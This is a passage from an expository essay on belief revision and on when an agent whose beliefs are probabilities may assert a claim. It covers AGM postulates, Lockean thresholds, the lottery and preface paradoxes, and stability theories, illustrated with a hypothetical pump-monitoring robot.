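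The robot also needs to be careful when it reinstates a claim. AGM's Recovery postulate for contraction, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, requires an agent that gives up p and then accepts it again to regain every belief it lost. In a well-known counterexample, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source says that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. Suppose the robot had reported from its bad gauge that pumps A and B both overheated, and then withdrew both reports. If an inspector found that at least one of them did overheat, a robot that obeyed Recovery would again say that both did. Contraction on a belief base doesn't have to satisfy Recovery, so a robot that used a belief base could report only what the inspector found.

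## What may an agent say if its beliefs are probabilities?

When the gauge shows a hot pump and the warning light is off, a robot that revises a set of beliefs has to decide which ones to give up. A robot whose beliefs are probabilities can divide its confidence among the explanations instead. It gives each possibility a credence and updates these by conditioning. After it learns E, its credence in A is

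P(A | E) = P(A and E)/P(E).

Suppose the robot starts out 97% confident that everything works. If it does, the robot would see this combination once in 10,000 readings, but it would see it far more often with a faulty gauge or a failed light. (The table leaves out the possibility that both have failed.)

| Possibility | Credence before | Chance of this reading | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
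| Everything works | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.000097 | 0.01 |
| Gauge faulty | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Light failed | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the last column. The robot is now almost sure that something is wrong but has no idea which part is at fault. Its designer still needs a rule that turns these numbers into sentences.

### Asserting what is probable enough

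The simplest rule sets a probability threshold. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) starts from the Lockean thesis that it is rational to believe a claim if its probability exceeds some fixed value. David Lewis held a similar view about speech, and *Norms of Assertion and Communication in Social Networks* (Olsson and Vallinder, 2013) quotes his 1976 remark that a truthful speaker asserts only what he takes to be very probably true. Olsson and Vallinder attribute a similar view to Igor Douven and contrast it with the view that only a probability of 1 can warrant an assertion.

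Lewis's rule concerns the speaker's actual credence, whereas Douven's requirement of reasonable belief concerns the credence the speaker ought to have. If a careless default setting gave the robot a credence of 0.99 that its gauge is sound, saying "my gauge is sound" would satisfy Lewis's rule but break Douven's.

In *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*, Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke (2021) use thresholds for several kinds of sentence and set the main one at 0.9 in their simulations. The last column applies their conditions to the robot after the mismatch.

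| Sentence | Condition | Example | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P(A) ≥ 0.9 | "The gauge or the light is faulty" (0.99) | Yes |
| A and C | P(A and C) ≥ 0.9 | "The gauge is faulty and the light works" (0.495) | No |
| If A, C | P(C given A) ≥ 0.9 | "If the gauge is sound, the light has failed" (0.98) | Yes |
| Likely A | P(A) > 0.5 | "The light has probably failed" (0.495) | No |

The conditional is the most useful thing the robot can say here, because the engineer can test the gauge. The condition for asserting it comes from Ernest Adams. Lewis (1986), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, calls Adams's thesis well established but denies that it can be explained in the obvious way, by giving conditionals truth conditions that make their probability of being true equal to the conditional probability.

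Speakers in this model also prefer more informative sentences, and listeners take that into account. In one example, Alex and Chris may come to a party. Either they come independently, each with probability 0.9, or they are a couple who usually come together or not at all, and Chris comes with probability 0.65. A speaker could say "If Alex comes, Chris will come" in either case. But a listener who started out thinking the two cases equally likely will, after hearing this, think they are a couple with probability 11/16, because a speaker who knew they were independent could have said that Chris was coming. An engineer may likewise take the robot's conditional as a sign that it can't say which part has failed.

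The threshold can be set from the rewards and penalties for true and false answers, as in the earlier calculation for a single hearer. Olsson and Vallinder ask instead which threshold would serve a whole community best if everyone followed it. Their simulated agents investigate whether p is true and share their view when their credence clears the threshold. They also learn how far to trust one another. A threshold does well if it raises the group's average credence in the truth. Requiring certainty was best in the limit of inquiry and communication, but a lower threshold did better in less idealized cases, probably because very cautious agents have little to tell each other early on.

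If the threshold for assertion were a credence of 1, our robot could say nothing, since no number of fallible readings can raise a credence from below 1 to exactly 1. Any lower threshold would let it say "Your ticket lost" in a big enough lottery, although *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) holds that you can't flatly say this even when the ticket is one of 20 million.

### The report that the robot may not assert

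If Alex and Chris come independently, each with probability 0.9, the speaker may say that Alex will come and may say that Chris will come. The speaker may not say that both will come, because the probability of that is only 0.81.

The problem is much worse in a long answer. Suppose the robot writes an inspection report containing 100 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.99. The probability that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot may assert each claim but not that all of them are true. If it comments on the whole report, it should say that the report probably contains a mistake.

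Human authors are in this position too. In David Makinson's preface paradox, an author believes each statement in a book but accepts in the preface that some mistakes remain. The robot can reach the same point once its report has 230 such claims, because the probability that at least one is false then passes 0.9. It may then assert all 230 claims and also assert flatly that at least one of them is false. Each of these 231 assertions obeys the rule, but they can't all be true.

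The figure of 0.37 assumes that the claims are independent. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, proves a bound that doesn't need this assumption. If each of k claims has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − kε. For 100 claims at 0.99 this bound is 0, so the individual credences alone don't guarantee a positive probability that the whole report is true.

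| How the 100 claims are related | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| They are all true or all false together | 0.99 |
| They are independent | 0.37 |
| Exactly one of them is false | 0 |

A report that depends entirely on one gauge closely resembles the case in the first row. The last row describes a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, where the claims are "ticket 1 lost", "ticket 2 lost" and so on.

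John Pollock thought that the lottery and the preface call for different treatment. In a lottery he would accept none of the claims about individual tickets, because together they defeat one another. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) points out that the same policy, applied to the preface, would leave the author with no justified belief in any statement in the book. Pollock separates the two because learning that one ticket lost makes the others more likely to win, whereas confirming one statement in a book makes an error somewhere less likely and so supports the rest. Kyburg replies that in many real lotteries the tickets win or lose independently, and the paradox arises there as well. Pollock's distinction doesn't help much with the robot's report either, because if the report's claims are independent, confirming one doesn't change the credences in the others.

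### Belief as willingness to bet

van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, work out which inferences survive when belief means a probability above a threshold c. By the same arithmetic that gave the assertion threshold, an agent believes a claim in this sense exactly when it can expect to profit from a bet at the matching odds. For c = 0.9, that means staking $9 to collect $10 if the claim is true.

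An agent of this kind believes everything it is certain of. If it believes p and is certain that p implies q, it also believes q. As long as c is at least 1/2, it never believes both a claim and its negation. But it can believe two claims without believing that both are true. For example, if c = 1/2 and three horses are equally likely to win a race, the agent believes of each horse that it will lose, since each of those claims has a probability of 2/3. It doesn't believe that horses 1 and 2 will both lose, because that has a probability of only 1/3.

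Even the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" can fail when "if" has its meaning from elementary logic. For example, an agent with a threshold c of 0.9 might give horse 2 a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. The agent believes that horse 1 won't win (0.95). It also believes that if horse 1 doesn't win then horse 2 will, which in elementary logic means only that one of those two will win (0.95). But it doesn't believe that horse 2 will win, because 0.9 is not above the threshold. Van Eijck and Renne give a complete set of axioms for a threshold of 1/2 and leave the problem open for higher thresholds.

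A bettor can accept this, because someone who takes a hundred independent bets at favourable odds, each with a 99% chance of winning, will probably lose at least one but can still expect an overall profit. Assertions raise a further problem because hearers combine them, and on Brandom's account hearers are entitled to claim whatever follows. An engineer who hears two assertions from the robot may validly draw a conclusion that the robot isn't confident enough to state.

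How much this matters depends on how she uses the report. If she uses it to decide which of 100 valves to replace, she acts on each claim separately, and one error affects only one valve. If she uses it to decide whether the plant is safe, and safety requires all 100 valves to be sound, she relies on all 100 claims being true together.

### Limiting the errors in a whole answer

Kyburg's response is to keep the threshold and give up the principle that an agent may accept a conjunction whenever it accepts the parts. He distinguishes accepting a contradiction, which is never probable, from accepting many claims that can't all be true. Scientists do the latter all the time, he argues. They are sure that each measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that a thousand measurements include at least one that isn't. ("Equally" is a slight exaggeration. If the errors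 are independent and normally distributed, the second probability is about 93%, and it would take some 2,200 measurements to match the first.)

The alternatives that he discusses keep the agent consistent at a strange price. One is to go through the probable claims in order and accept each unless it contradicts those already accepted. In a lottery, an agent following this rule accepts that every ticket but the last will lose and concludes that the last one will win. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a probable claim only if it is more probable than every claim that competes with it. But if the tickets have slightly unequal chances, the agent can rule them out one at a time, starting with the least likely, until it accepts that the likeliest ticket will win. That ticket's chance may still be tiny. A robot that sometimes can't combine its assertions seems preferable to one that announces lottery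 winners. (Stability theories of belief avoid both problems by demanding more than a high probability.)

Kyburg also lets an agent draw a conclusion from several accepted claims, but at a lower level of confidence than the claims themselves. If two claims are accepted at 0.99, a conclusion drawn from both can be accepted at a level of at least 0.98. For Kyburg, this level limits the decisions in which the agent may use a claim. It may use a claim accepted at 0.99 when the ratio of costs to benefits is between 1:100 and 100:1, but it may use the conclusion only when the ratio is between 1:50 and 50:1.

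Another response is to raise the threshold as the answer gets longer. For all n claims to be true together with probability t, each needs a credence of t^(1/n) if the claims are independent, or 1 − (1 − t)/n if the designer assumes nothing about how they are related. For t = 0.9, the requirements are as follows.

| Claims in the answer | If independent | With no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
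| 10 | 0.9895 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99895 | 0.999 |

The two columns hardly differ, so a designer may as well use the safer one. A robot that follows this rule may have to omit a claim from a long report even though it could have made that claim separately. It could also get around the rule by splitting its report into 100 messages, unless the designer counts together all the claims that the same person is likely to combine.

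A more flexible version limits the total error across the whole answer. Each claim adds 1 minus its credence to the total, and the robot may keep adding claims until the total reaches, say, 0.1. Suppose it wants to report five routine facts with credence 0.999 each and one doubtful claim, with credence 0.93, that the engineer most needs to hear. The routine facts add 0.005 and the doubtful claim adds 0.07, for a total of 0.075, so the robot may report all six. The uniform rule would require a credence of about 0.983 for each claim and would exclude the doubtful one.

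The total is also the expected number of false claims, whether or not the claims are independent. For the original report it is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the robot has to report every finding, it can begin with the preface, "Expect about one mistake in these hundred findings."

### When the agent must never assert falsely

Moses (2016) proves the knowledge of preconditions principle in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. It says that if a fact is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then the agent's *knowing* that fact is also a necessary condition. An agent knows p if p is true in every possible situation in which the agent's internal state is the same as it is now. So if a designer tolerates no false assertions, the agent may assert p only if it knows p.

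To prove this, suppose the robot says "yes, the light works" without knowing it. Then there is a possible situation in which the light doesn't work but the robot's internal state is the same. Moses assumes that an agent's internal state completely determines whether it performs the action. So the robot also says "yes" in that situation, where the answer is false. A robot that never says a false "yes" in any possible situation must therefore know that the light works whenever it says "yes".

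Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with enough money. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and has to refuse her. The condition in its specification is only about her balance, but the machine can't meet the specification without knowing that balance.

What an agent may say also depends on the rules other agents follow. In another example, an agent that holds the number 75 has to print the largest number in a network and nothing else. A neighbour sends it the number 100. If an agent further away might hold 150, the first agent must wait. But if every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the first agent can conclude from the same message that 100 is the largest, and print it.

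Something like Williamson's knowledge norm follows from the principle and a ban on false assertion. Unusually, this kind of knowledge doesn't require belief, and Moses allows that a lamp's switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp isn't lit. In other ways it is as demanding as knowledge in Friedman and Halpern's circuit example. If the light could have failed between two of the 24 readings, the robot doesn't know that the light works and may not say so.

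The demand becomes impossible if the agent itself may be faulty. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, describes systems in which a faulty agent may lie, break its rules or have false memories. No agent in such a system can know that any particular event took place, because there is always a possible situation in which it has the same memories and none of them is true. Agents there have to act on a weaker condition,

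B(p) = K(if I am working correctly, then p),

where K means "I know that". A robot that is working correctly will still never assert anything false on this basis.

The hearer learns correspondingly less. When the robot says "p", the engineer learns only that B(p) holds if the robot is working correctly, so she learns nothing if it is faulty. But if she knows that at most f robots are faulty, she can rely on a claim that f + 1 robots make, because at least one of them is working correctly. For example, if at most one robot is faulty, she can rely on a claim that two robots make.

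### When a few false assertions are acceptable

Most designers would settle for less, for example that at least 95% of the robot's assertions are true. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) shows that letting the robot assert only what it gives a credence of at least 0.95 isn't necessary to achieve this and, more surprisingly, isn't always sufficient.

In their main example, Alice and Bob try to fire at the same moment, and every message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. When Alice gets the signal, she sends Bob two messages. If at least one arrives, Bob replies "yes" and fires. Otherwise, he replies "no" and doesn't fire. Alice fires whatever he replies. When she fires, Bob does too with probability 0.99, which meets a requirement of 0.95. But with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, both her messages get lost and his "no" arrives, and she fires although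 she is certain that he won't.

If firing counted as asserting "Bob is firing now", Alice would meet her accuracy target but occasionally assert something she was certain was false. She can easily do better by not firing when she receives a "no", which raises the probability that Bob fires when she does to about 0.999.

To show that a threshold can be insufficient, Zamir and Moses describe an agent that chooses between two actions, α and α′, with equal probability. Let p be "I am not doing α". The agent's internal state is the same whichever action it chooses, so its credence in p is 1/2. Its credence in p therefore meets a threshold of 1/2 whenever it does α, but p is false every time. Similarly, if a machine tosses a coin and says "I am keeping quiet" only on heads, the statement is false whenever the machine makes it.

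Zamir and Moses note that the problem can also arise without such tricks, when the action is sending a message and p is about what the recipient will do later. Suppose the engineer will leave the pump running overnight unless the robot mentions it, in which case she will switch it off. The robot randomly decides, with probability 0.1, to tell her "You're going to leave the pump running." Before the choice, its credence that she will do so is therefore 0.9. The robot's assertion is false every time it makes it, even though it makes it only at a credence of 0.9.

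What restores the guarantee is an independence condition. For each internal state the agent can be in,

P(p and the agent asserts p | state) = P(p | state) × P(the agent asserts p | state).

In the pump example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the condition holds and the agent asserts p only when its credence is at least t, then p is true with probability at least t when the agent asserts it. Zamir and Moses prove that the condition always holds if the agent's state determines whether it asserts p. It also holds if p depends only on what has happened up to the moment of assertion.

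So a designer need worry little about the robot's reports of the pump's present temperature or last week's readings, even if the timing of its speech is partly random. Predictions that the hearer may act on need more care. The designer should make the decision to speak deterministic and ensure that the credence takes that decision into account. A robot that was certain to warn the engineer would then have a credence of 0 that she would leave the pump running, and the threshold would stop it from asserting that she would. A chatbot that picks its words by random sampling doesn't have this protection.

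Under the same condition, Zamir and Moses prove the more general result that the probability that an assertion is true equals the agent's average credence in the assertion when making it. If the robot makes half its assertions with credence 0.99 and half with credence 0.91, 95% of them will be true.

An auditor therefore can't infer from the robot's high accuracy that it kept to its threshold. Zamir and Moses construct cases in which an agent meets its accuracy target even though its credence is almost always slightly below the threshold. For instance, its credence could be 0.899 on 99% of occasions and 1 on the rest, which averages just over 0.9. But its credence can't often be far below the threshold. If 99% of an agent's assertions are true, its credence must be at least 0.9 in at least 90% of them. Otherwise, more than a tenth of its assertions would each have more than a 10% chance of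 being false, and the overall error rate would exceed 1%.

It seems sensible to set both an accuracy target and a minimum credence. The target protects hearers on average. Without the minimum, the designer could meet the target with a robot that, like Alice, sometimes acts when it is certain of being wrong.

### Where the first credences come from

These results use a single probability distribution for both the agent's credence in each state and how often things happen. In practice, the robot's prior credences come from its designer, and how often lights fail depends on the factory that made them.

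Suppose the robot's prior is that 1% of lights are faulty, but 20% of the batch it is working with are. A sound light always passes a simple test, and a faulty one passes half the time, independently on each test. The table shows the robot's credence that a light is sound, and the share of lights given that credence that are sound.

| Tests passed | Robot's credence | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.800 |
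| 1 | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.992 |

With a threshold of 0.99, the robot may say "the light is sound" without testing it, and a fifth of those assertions will be false even though the robot has conditioned correctly and obeyed its rule. More tests reduce the harm from the bad prior, which is another reason to require a minimum amount of evidence as well as a high credence. But tests help only if the robot is right about how often faulty lights pass them.

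Sometimes there is no sensible single prior. In Zamir and Moses's example, a random variable determines whether Alice gets the signal. If a person chose this instead, and nobody could assign a probability to the choice, then Bob, after receiving no message, would have no definite credence that Alice was firing. Zamir and Moses deal with this by fixing all such choices before they calculate anything, but a robot in the field can't fix the choices of the people around it.

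An agent can keep a set of priors and update each of them. Its credence in a claim is then a range, usually called an imprecise credence. Under Kyburg's rule, it may assert the claim only if the lower end of the range is above the threshold. Suppose the robot's priors for a faulty light run from 1% to 20%, so that the two columns of the table give the ends of its range. With a threshold of 0.95, it may not say "the light is sound" after one passed test, when the lower end is 0.889, but it may after three, when the lower end is 0.970. After the first test, it can still say "the light is probably sound" or give the engineer the whole range.

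If the independence condition also holds, this restores the accuracy guarantee as long as the set includes the correct prior. Including the correct prior in a set is easier for the designer than identifying it. If every prior in the set yields a credence of at least 0.95 whenever the robot speaks, the correct one does too, so at least 95% of the robot's assertions will be true.

Suppose the designer put every prior strictly between 0 and 1 in the set, to be sure of including the correct one. However many tests the light had passed, the set would contain a prior so low that the resulting credence in a sound light was still close to 0. The lower end of the range would never move, and the robot would never say anything about the light.

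## Given the same observations, where do the three models disagree?

Suppose three robots share the original log of 24 matching pump readings, plus a 25th reading in which the light is on while the gauge shows a cool pump. The engineer asks each robot whether the light is on exactly when the pump is hot. The first robot follows Katarzyniak's grounding rules, the second ranks possibilities by how surprising they would be, and the third has credences.

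### Before and after the 25th reading

After 24 readings, the 2005 rule lets the grounding robot say "I believe that the light is on exactly when the pump is hot." The 25th reading is a mismatch, so the robot can no longer use any of the three phrases. The 2018 rules exclude even more at that point. Of the twelve sentences Katarzyniak and Więcek list, which combine the three phrases with four patterns such as "on exactly when hot" and "on exactly when cool", the robot can't use any. The mismatch rules out the patterns in which light and heat go together, and the matches rule out the others.

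The ranking robot gives a faulty gauge a lower rank than a failed light, so it still says that the light is on exactly when the pump is hot, and adds that its gauge is faulty. It would begin with "I think" if its designer required a firmness above 1 for flat claims. The 24 matches don't affect this answer unless the designer used them to set the ranks.

The Bayesian robot starts from a uniform beta prior for the rate at which readings match. After m matches in n readings, its credence that the next reading will match is

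(m + 1)/(n + 2).

The probability that the next reading will match is 25/26, or about 0.96, after 24 matches, and 25/27, or about 0.93, after the mismatch. With an assertion threshold of 0.9, the robot says "the next reading will match" both times. With a threshold of 0.95, it can say this only before the mismatch, and then needs 13 more matches in a row before it may say it again.

| Robot | After 24 readings | After the 25th |
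|---|---|---|
| Grounding (2005 rule) | "I believe that the light is on exactly when the pump is hot" | Nothing |
| Ranking | "The light is on exactly when the pump is hot" | The same, and "my gauge is faulty" |
| Bayesian, threshold 0.9 | "The next reading will match" | The same |
| Bayesian, threshold 0.95 | "The next reading will match" | At most "the next reading will probably match" |

### The next reading and every reading

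The Bayesian robot hasn't answered the engineer's question, because "the next reading will match" allows many later exceptions and "exactly when" allows none. After 24 matches, the robot's credence that the next n readings will all match is 25/(25 + n), which is 0.5 for the next 25 readings, 0.2 for the next 100, and approaches 0 as n grows. Its credence that there will never be an exception is therefore 0. It was 0 even before the first reading, because a uniform prior assigns probability 0 to a rate of exactly 1. With this prior, the robot could not have said "yes" to the engineer even while every reading matched.

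A designer who thinks the light might be perfect has to include that possibility in the prior. Suppose half the prior goes to "no exceptions" and the other half is spread evenly over all the rates. The probability of 24 matches in a row is 1 if there are no exceptions and 1/25 under the other half of the prior, so the credence in "no exceptions" rises from 0.5 to 25/26. This is about 0.96 again, but now for the claim the engineer asked about. If sensors never err, the 25th reading then lowers it to 0, and the robot should say "no".

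Sensors do err, however. Let ε be the chance that a reading looks like a mismatch when there is no real exception, and let the spread-out half of the prior describe the rate at which the robot *records* matches. That half gives 24 matches followed by a mismatch a probability of 1/650, so the odds in favour of "no exceptions" after the 25th reading are

650 × ε × (1 − ε)^24 to 1.

| Chance of a false mismatch (ε) | "No exceptions", after 24 readings | "No exceptions", after the 25th | "The next reading will match", after the 25th |
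|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A sensor error rate of one in a hundred is enough to change the answer from "no" to "the light probably still tracks the heat, and that reading was probably a mistake". With a more reliable sensor, the same reading is more likely to be a real exception. The credence for the next reading changes much less, though it crosses a threshold of 0.95.

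### What is left when the robots share their assumptions

Suppose all three robots accept as a fact that the light was on while the pump was cool. The ranking robot has to give up the regularity, and the Bayesian robot's credence in it is 0, so both say "no". The grounding robot says nothing, because its language has no way to deny an equivalence. All three therefore agree that the regularity is no longer assertable. They originally disagreed because the grounding robot assumes that its stored readings are correct.

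The robots also disagree less if they all answer the question about the next reading. The grounding robot could treat "the light and the gauge agree" as a single property and use the share of past readings that had it, as Katarzyniak's rule for "and" does. That share is 24/25 = 0.96. This is above the robot's original belief ceiling of 0.95, so with that ceiling it would have to keep quiet. With a ceiling just below 1, as in the 2018 version, it could say "I believe that the next reading will match."

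Ranks and credences can be compared more directly. Hunter and Delgrande choose the history of events whose ranks have the smallest sum, much as a Bayesian would choose the one whose probabilities have the largest product. If each step in rank makes a possibility ten times less probable, a faulty gauge is ten times as probable as a failed light. If both explain the 25th reading equally well and nothing else explains it, the Bayesian robot's credence that the gauge is at fault is 10/11, or about 0.91, so at a threshold of 0.9 it gives the same answer as the ranking robot. The two explanations tied at 0.495 in the earlier Bayesian calculation for a mismatch only because the designer had supplied different numbers.

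The robots might also differ about whether the pump has changed. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) concludes that conditioning is the probabilistic version of revision and imaging is that of update. Imaging moves each possibility's probability to the nearest possibility in which the news is true. In the earlier case of pumps A and B, suppose the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 that A is the one running and 0.5 that B is. If it sees A running and conditions on that, it becomes certain that B is off. If it learns that somebody has just started A and images on that, its credence that B is running stays at 0.5. A robot that used the wrong rule could assert something false about B without having misread anything.

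Some disagreements remain whatever the assumptions. The ranking robot can always assert the conjunction of claims it can assert separately, but a robot with a probability threshold below 1 often can't. The models can also disagree because a higher credence isn't always a firmer one. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* describes an example of Julia Staffel's in which you draw marbles from a huge jar. If 19 of the first 20 are black, your credence that the last one will be black is about 0.95. If 900,000 of the first million are black, it is about 0.90, but much harder to shift. A threshold of 0.92 permits the claim only in the first case, whereas a rule based on how reluctant you would be to give up the belief favours the second.

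The designer also has to supply different things for each model. For example, Friedman and Halpern point out that many rankings fit the same set of beliefs, so the designer has to choose the ranking robot's first ranks.

| | Grounding | Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Dated readings, some processed and some archived | A rank for each possibility | A credence for each possibility, or counts in a beta distribution |
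| How it grades a claim | By a ratio of counted readings | By how surprising it would be if the claim were false | By how probable the claim is |
| What a counterexample does | Takes away all three phrases | Makes the robot give up its least firm belief, perhaps its trust in the gauge | Lowers the credence, to 0 only if sensors can't err |
| Does it keep reasons? | Yes, as readings | Only if the designer adds a log | Only as counts, if at all |
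| Do assertions combine? | No general rule | Yes | Not reliably, with a threshold below 1 |
| What the designer supplies | Thresholds for the phrases | First ranks and the firmness needed to assert | Priors, error rates and an assertion threshold |

### The threshold near 0.618

A designer may want the robot to update its credences on every reading and also to hold a set of beliefs whose consequences it can safely state. This requires a rule connecting credences to beliefs, and the simplest is to condition on each reading and then apply a Lockean threshold t. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, call this Lockean revision and compare it with AGM.

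Lockean revision always satisfies Success, Inclusion and Extensionality, three of the six basic AGM postulates. It can violate Closure and Consistency, as in the lottery paradox. More interestingly, it can also violate Preservation, which requires an agent to keep all its beliefs when new information is consistent with them. Preservation is equivalent to Vacuity given the other postulates.

In Shear and Fitelson's example, an urn holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. A robot with a belief threshold of 0.85 draws one object. It believes that the object isn't the red square, because its credence in that is 0.9. It then learns that the object is red. Nothing it believed excluded that, so an AGM robot keeps its belief, as Preservation requires, and concludes that the object is a circle. But the credence that the object isn't the red square has fallen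 to 2/3, so a Lockean robot gives the belief up. Shear and Fitelson prove that if the agent's initial beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, then whenever the Lockean agent violates Preservation, the AGM agent ends up with all of the Lockean agent's beliefs and some extra ones. They call AGM the more "risk-seeking" policy, which seems fair if the robot would assert that the object is a circle at a credence of 2/3.

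Suppose the robot's beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them. If it learns E, and nothing it believed excluded E, it can lose its belief in X only if the threshold is high enough.

- It didn't already believe E. Otherwise it would have believed "X and E" too, with a credence of at least t, and its credence in X given E would also have been at least t. So P(E) < t and P(X given E) < t, and multiplying them gives P(X and E) < t².
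- It didn't believe that X and E couldn't both be true. Otherwise, since it believed X, it would have believed that E was false. So P(X and E) > 1 − t.

Both can hold only if 1 − t < t², which requires t > (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Lockean revision satisfies all six basic postulates if the threshold t is above 1/2 and no higher than 0.618, and the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after it learns something. Shear and Fitelson's corollary mentions only the beliefs beforehand, while Genin's version also requires the later beliefs to be consistent and closed. This restriction matters because learning something can make consistent beliefs inconsistent. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the robot has a credence of 0.7 that everything works and 0.1 in each of three faults. Its beliefs are consistent and closed. If it learns that there is a fault, its credence in each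 of the three rises to 1/3, so it believes of each one that it isn't the fault, although one of them must be.

Thresholds *above* 0.618 have a different advantage, which is that learning something the agent already believes never makes it reverse another belief. Suppose the robot's threshold is 0.6, and its credences are 0.2 that the gauge and the light both work, 0.4 that only the gauge does, and 0.4 that only the light does. It believes that the gauge works and that the light works, since its credence in each is 0.6. If a technician confirms that the gauge works, the robot's credence that the light works drops to 1/3, so it now believes that the light has failed. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) examines five principles that AGM validates and finds that the ban on such reversals is the only one that Lockean theories can satisfy in general, and only with a threshold above 0.618.

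A designer is unlikely to choose a threshold of 0.618 for flat assertions, because by the earlier formula it fits a penalty of only about 1.6 points for a false claim against 1 point for a true one. At 0.9 or 0.95, the designer should expect the robot to occasionally withdraw a claim because of news that doesn't contradict it. These results don't depend much on the robot becoming certain of what it learns. Shear and Fitelson expect most of them to hold for gentler ways of changing credences, such as Jeffrey conditionalization, which can raise a credence without raising it to 1. The revision rule in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* is closely related to Jeffrey conditionalization.

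### Beliefs that stay probable

Leitgeb's *The Stability of Belief* keeps beliefs consistent and closed under logical consequence by requiring that a belief's credence be high and stay high when the agent conditions on anything its beliefs don't exclude. If "high" means above 1/2, the robot can check this by listing the possibilities and confirming that each one it keeps open is more probable than all the excluded ones put together.

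Before the mismatch in the earlier Bayesian example, the robot's credences were 0.97 that everything works, 0.02 that the gauge is faulty and 0.01 that the light has failed. It may believe that everything works, since 0.97 is more than 0.03. After the mismatch, its credences are 0.01 that everything works and 0.495 for each of the two faults. It may then believe that either the gauge or the light is at fault, but not that the gauge is, because 0.495 is less than 0.505.

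Leitgeb proves that the stable claims form a nested series like Grove's spheres, so an agent can use them for AGM revision. With the original credences, the innermost sphere is "everything works", the next adds a faulty gauge and the last adds a failed light. The ranking robot puts these possibilities in the same order, with ranks of 0, 1 and 2.

To agree with AGM, Leitgeb's theory has to let the threshold for belief shift with the evidence. Suppose the robot learns from a self-test only that something is broken. Revising by the spheres, it concludes that the gauge is faulty, at a credence of 2/3. In Leitgeb's theory, the threshold for belief is the credence of the strongest claim the agent believes, so the threshold has fallen from 0.97 to 0.67. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) objects that it is unclear why such a shift should be rational, unless one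 already accepts the AGM postulates for other reasons. The shift looks even worse for assertion. A false claim does the engineer as much harm after the self-test as before, so the threshold for a flat claim should stay the same.

Requiring stability can also keep an agent from asserting something it has excellent evidence for. Genin describes a doctor whose credence that a patient will survive exactly n months is 1/2ⁿ. The doctor is more than 99.9% confident that the patient won't survive the year. But for any month, the chance that he dies in that month equals the chance that he lives longer, so no limit is stable and she may believe nothing about how long he has. If she moves a tiny amount of probability from the third month to the first, she may believe that he will be dead within two months. The theory's verdicts also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. In a large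 fair lottery, it forbids the belief that ticket 1 will lose if the agent distinguishes every ticket, but allows it if the agent distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "some other ticket wins".

### Updating beliefs without consulting the credences

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, start instead from the requirement that the robot's beliefs *track* its credences, meaning that revising the beliefs always gives the same result as conditioning the credences and then forming beliefs from them. Suppose the robot answers questions from its beliefs, revising them as readings come in during the day, but recalculates its credences only at night and forms new beliefs from them in the morning. If the two methods disagree, the robot will give the engineer different answers on Tuesday morning than on Monday evening, although it has observed nothing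 in between.

An ordinary threshold fails this test, even when the designer sets it high enough to avoid a contradiction. Suppose ticket 1 has a 1/2 chance of winning and tickets 2 and 3 have 1/4 each. A robot with a threshold of 3/4 believes that tickets 2 and 3 will lose. If it also believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that ticket 1 will win. Then someone withdraws ticket 3. Ticket 1's chance of winning rises to 2/3, and ticket 2's chance of losing falls to 2/3. Both are below the threshold, so the robot has to give up its belief that ticket 1 will win, even though this has become more likely.

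AGM can't satisfy the requirement either. Lin and Kelly prove that if a question has at least three possible answers, no sensible rule can track conditioning and obey both of AGM's Inclusion and Preservation postulates. They call a rule sensible if it never accepts a contradiction and doesn't drop an answer because that answer has become more probable. It must also accept each full answer for some range of credences, and accept only a disjunction of answers for some other range.

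They think Preservation is the principle to give up. Suppose at most one of your two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford. Nogot has shown you car keys, so your credence is 0.6 that he owns one, 0.3 that Havit does and 0.1 that neither does. You believe that one of them owns a Ford. Then you learn that Nogot was only pretending to own one. This doesn't contradict your belief, so Preservation requires you to keep it and conclude that Havit owns a Ford. But Nogot's keys were your main reason for the belief, and your credence in it has dropped from 0.9 to 0.75.

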